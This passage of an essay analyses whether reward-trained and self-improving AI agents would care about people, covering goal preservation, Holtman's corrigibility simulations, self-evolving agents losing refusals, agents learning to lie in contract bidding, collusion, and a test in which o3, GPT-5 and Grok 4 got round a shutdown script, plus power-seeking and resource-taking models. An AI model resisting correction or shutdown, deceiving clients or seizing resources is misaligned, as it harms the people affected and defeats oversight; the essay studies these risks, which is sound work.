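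He also considers an agent that is nice by accident and gets rewarded for it. If the reward comes when a supervisor smiles, he expects the agent to learn to want smiles. A smile is easier to recognise than another person's welfare, comes closer in time to the reward and predicts it more reliably. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives a similar example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they see it following rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot will come to want its owner to notice it following rules, but won't take pride in following them when alone.

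Byrnes believes that the human brain also works by reinforcement learning and planning, which makes human kindness an apparent counterexample. He attributes that kindness to an unusual reward function. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* traces compassion and the sense of justice, directly or indirectly, to innate rewards centred on two old parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. On this account, human kindness shows that some reward function can produce concern, but not that an ordinary one would.

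Evolution found that reward function by trying an enormous number of variants. Byrnes cites an estimate that this took as much computation as training GPT-5 about a quadrillion times. Developers can afford few large training runs and search over only a handful of settings. Wang and colleagues ran such an outer search, but over tiny networks in games that took little computation to repeat. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* therefore calls for research into which rewards, if any, would make an AI care about people for their own sake. One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. In comments on the same post, Byrnes doubts that it would suffice, partly because a program would first have to find what corresponds to a person's values in its own unlabelled model of the world.

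One reader replied that reinforcement learning might instead give the agent a collection of attractions and aversions that it never turns into a plan for getting reward. Many human values seem to be like this, and Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target supports this view. Byrnes thinks that argument applies to agents that learn habits without planning, and he expects AGI to plan. He also points out that an agent's goals can differ from the exact reward function without including concern for anyone.

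The game experiments support his account of the default fairly well. Concern appeared when designers added a term for others' rewards, which the programs could read or estimate in a simple simulation. Nobody knows how to write that term for people in the real world. The evidence for his prediction about smiles is weaker. CoinRun agents learned to run right when that was easier than seeking the coin, but later maze experiments showed that it is hard to predict which of two features a network will learn.

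Byrnes exempts today's language models because he thinks their actions come mostly from imitating human text, but he believes that their reinforcement learning pushes them somewhat towards ruthlessness. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects the problem to return in full with a later kind of AI that learns from reward functions written in code. His disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore partly about which systems will matter most. Researchers could study the transition from imitation to reinforcement learning by giving copies of one pre-trained model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that don't involve anyone's welfare. At each stage, they could test whether a copy gives up reward to help a person when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

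## Whether a self-improving system keeps the objective it learned

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the reward function and the training method, and they decided when training stopped. A self-improving system makes some of these choices itself, so whatever regard for others it has at the start could grow, fade or stay the same. Much depends on what the system changes:

- It may rewrite its own program, including the part that states its objective.
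- It may train a successor, or retrain its own network on data it has produced. It then chooses the lessons, but the learned objective depends on how the network generalises from them.
- It may leave its network as it is and add to its memory, instructions or tools. A language model reads its notes along with each new task, so the notes can change what it does.

AI systems already do part of the work of building better ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the feedback loops to sustain themselves. The evidence on what happens to a system's values as it improves itself therefore comes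 from proofs about ideal agents, simulations, and experiments in which a language-model agent changes one part of itself.

### Judging a new goal by the present one

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. Suppose the courier could swap its reward function for one that rewards tidy shelves. After the swap, it would tidy shelves and deliver fewer parcels. But it has to decide while its reward function still counts parcels, so it would evaluate the swap as a loss.

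*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that this argument works only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In the paper's model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

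| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | either policy | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | Doesn't mind changing itself and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have after the change | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

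One example is a chess program that earns reward for winning and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic program sets the function to return 1 whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if it never makes another good move. A realistic program leaves the function alone, because changing it would make its later self stop trying to win.

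The realistic agent calculates the value of an action a as

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′) ],

where h is everything that has happened so far, h′ is the same history with the action and its result added, and u is the present utility function. π′ is the policy that the agent will follow after the action, and V is the future utility of that policy, still measured by u. A new goal enters this sum only through π′. It is therefore worth exactly as much to the agent as the behaviour it would lead to, measured by the old goal.

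Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that restriction and showed that every optimal realistic agent will keep acting well according to its original utility function, even if it chooses at random between equally good actions.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of tampering. The realistic chess program would not rewrite its utility function, but if that function counts reward received, the program might rewrite the chessboard software to send reward for lost games. An agent that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is mistaken, so it will resist designers who try to correct it.

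### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent in charge of a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, which earn a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, which earn 1 each. The people in this world gradually discover the drawbacks of petrol cars, and at the end of step six they press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use its spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. The simulation finds the best plan by exact calculation, so the agent makes no mistakes.

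Without a safeguard, the agent lobbies for delay whenever it has any influence. When it lobbies, it builds one fewer petrol car and loses a reward of 2. Each step of delay lets it build ten petrol cars for a reward of 20 instead of ten electric cars for a reward of 10. If one round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the delay adds about 6 to its reward before discounting.

Holtman removed this incentive with a one-off payment at the moment of the press:

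payment = (expected reward if the button had stayed unpressed) − (expected reward now that it is pressed).

The payment exactly offsets the agent's loss, so the agent gains nothing by moving the date. In the simulation, the agent then built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, without lobbying.

At step three, Holtman let the agent change this reward function without reducing production. The agent avoided creating successors with a "materially different" function, which Holtman defines as one that leads to actions that no longer maximise the current function. One option changed the reward for electric cars before the press. The agent was indifferent to new values of 0.5 or 1.5, because petrol cars would still earn more and its successor would build the same cars. It refused any value of 2 or more. At 2.5, for example, a successor would build ten electric cars per step,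 which would earn 10 under the current function instead of 20. Another option changed the reward for petrol cars after the press. The agent was indifferent to a value of 0.5 but refused values of 1 or more, because a successor might then go back to building petrol cars.

The agent would still change its reward function if offered enough in return. In a further simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor immediately resumed lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the Cat offered 5,006 cars. But such a large penalty might lead an agent to spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or to pay anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

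### Indifference lasts as well as concern

These results hold whatever the objective rewards. If the courier that counts only parcels could make itself care enough about the sorter that it would take the detour and spare the shelves, it would refuse, because the detour would lower its score by 0.02 under its present reward function.

Suppose the courier already has a term for the sorter's welfare, with a caring coefficient of 0.05, and the sorter can expect a future reward of 0.5 with its shelves intact and 0 without them. The detour is worth 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.865 to this courier, and the short route is worth 0.86. If it deleted the term, it would take the short route, which is worth less under its current objective, so it keeps the term.

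The courier's margin for keeping the term is only 0.005, so it would agree to delete the term in exchange for a better motor worth an extra 0.01 in faster deliveries, just as Holtman's agent accepted the Cat's cars. A coefficient of a trillionth has no protection at all in this example, because the courier would wreck the shelves with or without it and could delete the term to save memory without losing anything. An AI is more likely to keep a tiny concern if it expects to act on it one day, for instance when it has resources to spare, because deleting the concern would then change its later behaviour.

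Goal preservation therefore makes the first objective matter more, but it doesn't add any concern for the welfare of others. If training usually leaves an agent indifferent to others, an agent that improves itself under an explicit objective will usually stay indifferent.

### Networks without a written objective

A language model's goal isn't written in a line of code that it could copy into a successor. If it trains a new network, that network may learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, which is the same problem human developers face. Holtman's agent avoided this problem because it could predict exactly what each successor would do.

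The measure of success may also change as a system improves itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob and Jovanović, 2026) describes a self-improving system whose evaluators improve together with the agents they grade. The system outperformed a version with a fixed evaluator on a programming benchmark. Iacob and Jovanović tied a grader of mathematical proofs to marks given by people, which limits how far its standard can drift. Without a constraint like this, an agent could pass every test of improvement and still end up far from its designers' original goal.

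Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how self-improvement affects the safety of existing systems. All the models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving programming tasks gave unsafe answers to harmful requests more often afterwards. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps that the researchers tracked. A short round of safety training at the end raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

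Training themselves on programming tasks they invented and solved made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, researchers supply the bad examples. The maze agents kept their old attractions through a second stage that didn't penalise those attractions, but the drop in refusals makes that result less reassuring, because inventing and solving programming tasks doesn't obviously penalise refusals either.

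Other agents kept the same network but changed their memory or workflow. One summarised useful strategies from its own programming work over three rounds and read them before each new task. Another adjusted the steps it used to produce and combine answers. The table shows how often each agent refused to write harmful code. The last column shows the results with a short added instruction, which told the first agent to treat its memories as references and the second to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

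| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | After with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow, which looked safe, generated three answers and picked the best. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and complete harmful code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

Refusing such requests protects other people, whether or not the model has any concern for them. Another experiment comes closer to testing how an agent treats the person it is dealing with. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with a rating for each action. On average, the models followed the well-rated pattern against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of new cases, and they never did so without the records.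 One medical agent, given records in which reassurance was rated highly, told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so the rate shows how easily a misleading record can override a model's judgement, not how often agents would collect one.

In another experiment, a customer-service agent built its own record over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. An agent's treatment of others can thus change abruptly after a single experience, and a developer who tested this one at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

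### Rules that wear away, and lies that win

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra training could make good habits resistant to later experience. They trained a small model to use a programming tool for mathematics, then gave it a growing number of easy problems that didn't require the tool. By the fifth round, it used the tool on only 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model, without the extra training, finished with 50.3% accuracy.

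In the next experiment, each of eight agents could join a secret agreement. If enough joined, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise, they lost 20%. With a threshold of four, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, and the more effective of two training methods cut this to 35.7%. Over three rounds, the trained agents saw that collusion was profitable, and the rate rose again. At thresholds of six or eight, early failures discouraged them. Agents that stayed out neither gained nor lost capital, so the game tests how well a trained rule holds up but reveals little about concern for the victims of breaking it.

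*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had six models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios, without telling them to deceive. Each bidder knew its own weaknesses, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed, so lying would harm the client. After one session, an agent could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its strategy once.

After one revision, all six models lied in a larger share of their turns, rising from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok-4. GPT-5's rate of winning contracts also rose, from 6% to 48%. But every model was already lying before the revision, at least once in 84% or more of its sessions. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but a single revision isn't enough to establish that.

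When told to revise their strategies towards honesty, the agents lied in fewer turns, about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session, compared with under four after an unguided revision. Telling an agent to be good may therefore change how it misleads others without reducing how much it misleads them. GPT-4o judged the bids and the lies in these experiments, although its judgements agreed closely with people's.

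Restoring an earlier version of an agent's instructions may not undo such changes. A pilot experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's description of itself, let it gather 50 memories under the new description, and then put the old description back. After the restoration, the agent's answers still differed from those of an unedited agent by about 98% as much as before. The memories may have preserved the new behaviour. However, the pilot compared the text of the answers, and small changes in a language model's input can alter its wording a great deal, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's character had changed lastingly or only its phrasing.

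### What reflection might do to a weak concern

All these agents reacted to ratings, scores or outcomes. A more capable system might also examine its own values and try to resolve conflicts between them. Some people expect this process to destroy a weak concern for humans, while others might expect it to broaden that concern.

On the pessimistic view, an AI that cares a little about people would keep only the parts of that concern that fit its other goals and rebuild them into something else. People already do this with animals they like. They breed dogs to be prettier and more obedient, and some would stop predators from hunting if they could. With unlimited power, they might create beings that satisfied every feeling people have about animals but were no longer animals in any ordinary sense. Most people wouldn't redesign their friends this way, but human ideas of how to treat a friend developed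 over many generations in which people who were treated badly could complain and often make others listen. An AI that revised its values alone would get no such complaints.

On the optimistic view, making its values more consistent leads a system to care about more agents. In tests by Cassel and colleagues, Claude and Gemini favoured their own model families. A model that noticed this bias in itself and found no good reason for it might start to treat outsiders equally well, or it might decide that it had been too generous to its own family.

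In the warehouse example, consistency alone doesn't determine whether the courier spares the sorters' shelves. Suppose the courier has a caring coefficient of 0.05 for a brown sorter and 0 for a grey one that is otherwise identical, and it takes the detour only for a coefficient above 0.04. It could treat the sorters equally by setting both coefficients to 0.05, to 0, or to their average of 0.025. It would spare both sorters' shelves at 0.05 and wrecks them at either of the lower values.

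An agent that judged every revision by one explicit objective would have reason to make these changes only if they improved its behaviour by that objective. The argument from reflection therefore applies best to systems with conflicting dispositions, such as language models. What they do will depend on which disposition most influences their reflection.

In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning made models' choices more consistent, but its effect on peer protection differed between models, so it is unclear whether reasoning also makes models kinder. The models in these tests were not revising their values.

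Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new version, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In 54 runs, the two Claude models always decided to stop, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once continued for 101 rounds. All six models wrote down honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, and these remained even after more than 100 revisions.

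This counts against the idea that values drift quickly whenever a model can edit them. But the network doing the editing never changed, so the same dispositions produced every draft. These are also only stated values, and concern for others is not among the three that all the models shared. A harder test would measure whether a model becomes more or less willing to give up its place in a computing queue after 100 revisions.

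Stated values were less stable when the agent had a score to improve. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a programming agent running on Claude Opus 5 one of four short value statements based on a psychological theory of human values. One of the four was self-transcendence, which in that theory includes concern for the welfare of others. The agent spent 15 sessions improving a program, with ten runs for each statement.

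On one task, the agent could rewrite its statement as it worked. The gap between the best and worst average scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. In a preliminary reading, the statements had grown to several times their original length and had mostly become specific to the task. Concern for others could disappear this way, replaced by advice about the current program, without any decision to abandon it. The task involved no one the agent could treat well or badly, so these runs can't show whether its behaviour towards others would have changed too.

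Liang and colleagues suggest that a future system could select value statements by how well agents perform with them. In their tests with fixed statements, agents given the self-transcendence statement, which expresses concern for others, scored better than agents without any values at packing circles into a square, but much worse at the number puzzle 2048 and slightly worse on average across six tasks. Selection by score might therefore keep or discard the statement depending on the task, regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare.

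## What changes when one agent far outgrows the others

An agent can start treating others differently even if its objective stays the same. Suppose the courier, whose reward function counts only parcels, fits itself with an arm that opens the gate. The sorter that used to hold the gate open then loses its instrumental value. If an agent preserves others because they are useful, it may stop once it has improved itself enough not to need them.

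### Keeping a partner or replacing it

A small calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows which circumstances matter. A partner yields s per step for an agent and uses resources that would be worth r per step to the agent. The agent could do the work itself, which would cost c once, for new equipment perhaps, and yield q per step from then on. With a discount factor of g (the γ of the earlier formulas), a steady income of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − g), so the two plans are worth

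keep: (s − r)/(1 − g),

replace: q/(1 − g) − c.

The agent keeps the partner if the first is larger, which simplifies to

c(1 − g) > q + r − s.

The table uses s = 10, r = 4 and c = 20.

| Agent's own work (q) | Discount factor (g) | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 60 | 0 | Keeps the partner |
| 9 | 0.9 | 60 | 70 | Replaces the partner |
| 9 | 0.8 | 30 | 25 | Keeps the partner |

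In the second row, the partner still does the job better than the agent, producing 10 per step to the agent's 9. But the agent gains by replacing it. The agent loses 1 per step in output and 2 per step from the one-time loss of making the switch, spread over the future, but frees resources worth 4. The formula doesn't include the partner's welfare, so even a partner the agent keeps may be doing badly.

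### What growth does to each side of the balance

The courier needed the sorter because it could not open the gates itself. Similarly, the selfish hunters in Kong and colleagues' game had reason to work together because neither could catch a stag alone. A hunter strong enough to catch one alone would get all 10 points instead of 5. In the building with three docks, three of the four final outcomes included a working sorter. If the courier learns to open the gates, it can also reach each dock with the sorter out of action, which adds three outcomes. A working sorter is then part of only three outcomes out of seven, and the chance that a randomly drawn reward function favours one drops from 75% to 43%.

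This can also happen when growth is gradual. If q starts at 2 and rises by 1 each step, the agent in the illustration replaces its partner at the seventh step, when q reaches 9. Expecting to improve gives it no reason to act sooner, since it can keep using the partner in the meantime. It would have a reason to act early if waiting made replacement harder, for instance because the partner had realized it would be replaced.

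Others may also be able to retaliate or withhold their cooperation. The social-dilemma experiments mostly involved agents of similar ability, and Kong and colleagues' gift-giving agents learned to cooperate partly because an agent that harmed others stopped receiving gifts. An agent that earns a thousand times more by itself than it could receive from others would lose little if the gifts stopped. In the second row of the table, the agent gains 10 by replacing its partner. If the partner could fight back and cause a loss of 60, a 20% chance of success would deter the agent because the expected loss would be 12, but a 10% chance would not.

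But the ability to retaliate can also put a partner in danger. Tarsney mentions the worry that an AI might wipe out or enslave people so that they could never threaten its power. An agent that becomes too strong for anyone to hurt loses one reason to hold back and one reason to attack first. Which loss matters more depends on how much it would have gained by attacking.

A short planning horizon protects a partner only if replacing it would eventually bring the agent more reward. In the illustration with q = 9, the agent switches from keeping the partner to replacing it at a discount factor of 0.85. In the maze experiments by Harris and Suo, the advantage of being able to trap the other agent also appeared only in far-sighted agents. But if the partner yields more than q + r, the agent keeps it no matter how patient the agent is.

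An agent that preserves its goals would probably preserve its discount factor too, because the discount factor is part of how it evaluates any change. But self-improvement can let it plan further ahead. At g = 0.9, an agent that can foresee only ten steps would keep its partner, because the gains from replacing it wouldn't make up for the loss of 20. If the agent could foresee eleven steps, the gains would exceed 20 and it would replace the partner, even with the same discount factor.

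Finally, an agent with few options may have no use for what its partner consumes. The sorter was safest in the building where its parts were worthless. If the courier learns to build machinery out of them, r rises, and a high enough r is sufficient for the courier to give up the sorter. With q = 2 and g = 0.9, the agent gives up its partner once r exceeds 10, even though its own work replaces only a fifth of what the partner produced.

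New options can also favor the partner. Better tools can make the partner more productive, which raises s, and an agent with new projects may find new jobs for others to do. Economists who expect people to keep working alongside very capable AI rely on this possibility.

### The argument from trade

The case for trade goes back to the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows how two sides can both gain from trade even when one is far better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 20 gates, while a person can write one report or inspect one gate. In the time it takes to inspect a gate, the AI could write five reports, but the person could write only one. If the AI gives the person three reports for inspecting a gate, the AI saves two reports, and the person ends the hour with three instead of one.

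*AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to artificial general intelligence, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and so can specialise and trade with them, which would raise human productivity. One defence of the argument in the post's discussion calls it plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist. An AI could use its computing power to diagnose thousands of other scans instead of doing tasks that require judgement and context, so it makes sense to leave those tasks to the human.

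Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade in the simple model, but the gain may be tiny. The AI in the example needs three minutes for an inspection that takes a person an hour. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for a dollar an hour, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than five cents for the hour. The trade still benefits both sides, but the person can't live on five cents an hour. Econlib also notes that the theory doesn't settle how the two sides divide the benefits, and asks what happens to wages if computing becomes cheap enough. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour.

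Dealing with people may also take more effort than their work is worth. A commenter under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines making dinner from $77 worth of ingredients when a toddler offers to do it. Somebody would have to supervise, check the result and wait longer for a worse meal, so the toddler's help could have negative value. An AI might have the same problem with people if it could use a robot body under its direct control instead. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues more broadly that the economics writer Noah Smith's version of the trade argument relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold under strong AI.

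*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories once cars arrived. It also did not ensure that Europeans reaching a new continent would profit more from trading with its inhabitants than from taking their land, because the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

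The model of trade assumes that both sides keep what they own, and it compares trading with working separately. The replacement inequality adds the option of taking the partner's resources. Rearranged, it reads

c(1 − g) + (s − q) > r.

The left side is how much the stronger agent gives up per step by replacing its partner, and the right side is how much it gives up by keeping the partner. Trade protects the partner only when the left side is larger. In the second row of the table, the left side is 3 and the right side is 4, so the partner loses its resources even though it is still the better worker.

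In human societies, courts and police also protect people by penalizing theft. This penalty enters the inequality through c. Somebody must be strong enough to enforce the law against the agent, though, so the trade argument depends on others' ability to retaliate or on the agent's own respect for the rules. Defenders of this argument could reply that an AI economy would need secure property too, and that AIs might not want to weaken a system that protects them from each other. This is plausible as long as there are many AIs of similar strength.

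### When nearly every outcome is within reach

Tarsney thinks that results about instrumental convergence predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility likes having absolute power at least as much as any other situation, because it can then bring about its favourite outcome.

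This settles cases that Tarsney's other results left open, such as whether a courier with unknown goals would keep the sorter or take its parts. If one of those plans gave the courier absolute power, it would be happy to choose that plan whatever its goals. Tarsney allows that absolute power may be impossible, but he argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility.

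How much an agent would risk for such power depends on how well it can expect to do without it. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth 0.6. The agent should try if its chance of success is above 60%. If doing nothing is worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power requires large sacrifices. He also contrasts agents that could gain absolute power with agents in a world like today's, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to it and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may be of little use in predicting what agents in such a world will do.

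Tarsney's analysis assumes agents that care only about outcomes, but an agent with a strong enough aversion to seizing power would refuse even absolute power. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should treat aversion to power and attraction to it as equally likely. This doesn't rule out Carlsmith's hope that training will make AIs reject certain actions, because we do know something about trained systems.

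When one agent gains nearly absolute power, the others lose most of theirs. Two agents that want different things and won't defer to each other cannot both be able to secure whatever outcome they like. The stronger agent does not have to destroy the weaker one, but it no longer needs the weaker one's help, so the weaker agent's instrumental value stops protecting it. The weaker agent's fate then depends on whether the stronger agent's favourite outcome includes it. While the stronger agent is still gaining power, the weaker one may be valuable as an ally, so good treatment during that period is poor evidence about treatment afterwards.

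### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open, which suggest that a capable agent would generally stop its designers from deactivating it if it physically could. Extrapolating from this, they conjecture that very far-sighted agents will usually gain power by gathering resources at others' expense.

Thorstad objects that the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources is taken without extended argument. Avoiding shutdown matters most once an agent is already doing something terrible, because it explains why people couldn't stop the agent, but not why the agent would set out to disempower them.

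Thorstad considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is that an agent may need to take as much as possible to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them off. He replies, following Gallow, that a world without people might offer fewer options, and that an agent could value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But the theorems define power as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and an agent could seek that ability in order to help humanity or save the whales.

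He separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Something would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people try to rule the world, and he thinks most people would find the prospect unappealing.

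Current models do sometimes avoid shutdown, but this doesn't supply the missing step either. In his companion paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad discusses a 2026 test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and went on solving problems in 88% to 95% of cases. A prompt telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Nobody in the scenario stood to suffer significant harm, and the models may just have been trying to finish the work.

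Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the conjecture. A proof would need to show that the replacement inequality holds for most goals, meaning that the agent would gain more from the resources people use than it would lose by giving up their work and removing them. Harris and Suo's blocked corridor shows a far-sighted agent gaining from another's loss, but it is a single example from one maze. On the other hand, Thorstad would refrain from robbing the bank because he values other people's welfare, and the dispute is about whether an AI would value it at all. An agent that didn't would refrain only while robbery was risky or unprofitable, and robbery would become less risky as the agent outgrew everyone else.

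### What would keep the conditions in place

The conditions last longer if progress is slow. In the illustration, halving the rate at which q rises postpones the partner's replacement from the seventh step to the thirteenth. The delay is useful only if people spend it making themselves harder to replace or learning to build better goals into the agent, because otherwise the outcome is the same.

Shared progress could do more, because it limits how far any one system gets ahead. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* describes a scenario in which AIs in 2050 warn people that someone could turn a particular virus into a superweapon. Millions of AIs then work on vaccines, so the opportunity is gone by the time a malevolent AI is clever enough to use the virus. The malevolent AI also has to work in secret, while the others can work openly and with people's help.

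This requires the other AIs to be at least roughly on humanity's side. If their goals are unrelated to people's welfare, a balance of power among them would protect each AI from the rest, and people would benefit only if some AI had a reason to protect them too. In the replacement inequality, a rival AI's retaliation increases what an attacker loses by attacking that rival. It increases what the attacker loses by taking resources from humans only if the rival would defend those humans.

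People could also try to keep AI systems dependent on them, for example by controlling electricity, repairs or legal authority. Dependence protects people's continued operation better than their welfare, and perhaps only for the few whose work the system needs. It also gives a self-improving system a motive to become independent. In the illustration with g = 0.9, keeping the partner is worth 60, while replacing it is worth 70 if the agent can do the work at q = 9. An agent with q = 2 would give up as much as 10 in value for an upgrade that raised q to 9, and would then no longer need the partner. Designers who rely on dependence would have to keep every such upgrade out of reach or ensure that the agent would lose more value than it gained by upgrading.

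Terminal concern for the partner behaves differently, because it doesn't require the partner to be useful. If the partner's existence is worth w per step to the agent for its own sake, the agent keeps the partner when

c(1 − g) + (s − q) + w > r.

If the agent outgrows the partner until it can do the same work equally well at no cost, then c = 0 and q = s. Only w remains on the left, so the agent keeps the partner only if w exceeds r. If the agent cared about the partner's welfare, and not just its existence, it would also have a reason to treat the partner well.

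A small w may be enough if r shrinks as the agent gets richer, but not if resources keep their value or the agent keeps finding better uses for them. Thorstad describes a dangerous kind of misalignment, rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goals so strongly that the progress it could feasibly make on them outweighs the harm of disempowering people. Growth makes this more likely because more progress becomes feasible. A concern strong enough to restrain the agent when overriding it would gain only 4 may be too weak when the gain is 4,000, even if self-modification has left the concern unchanged.
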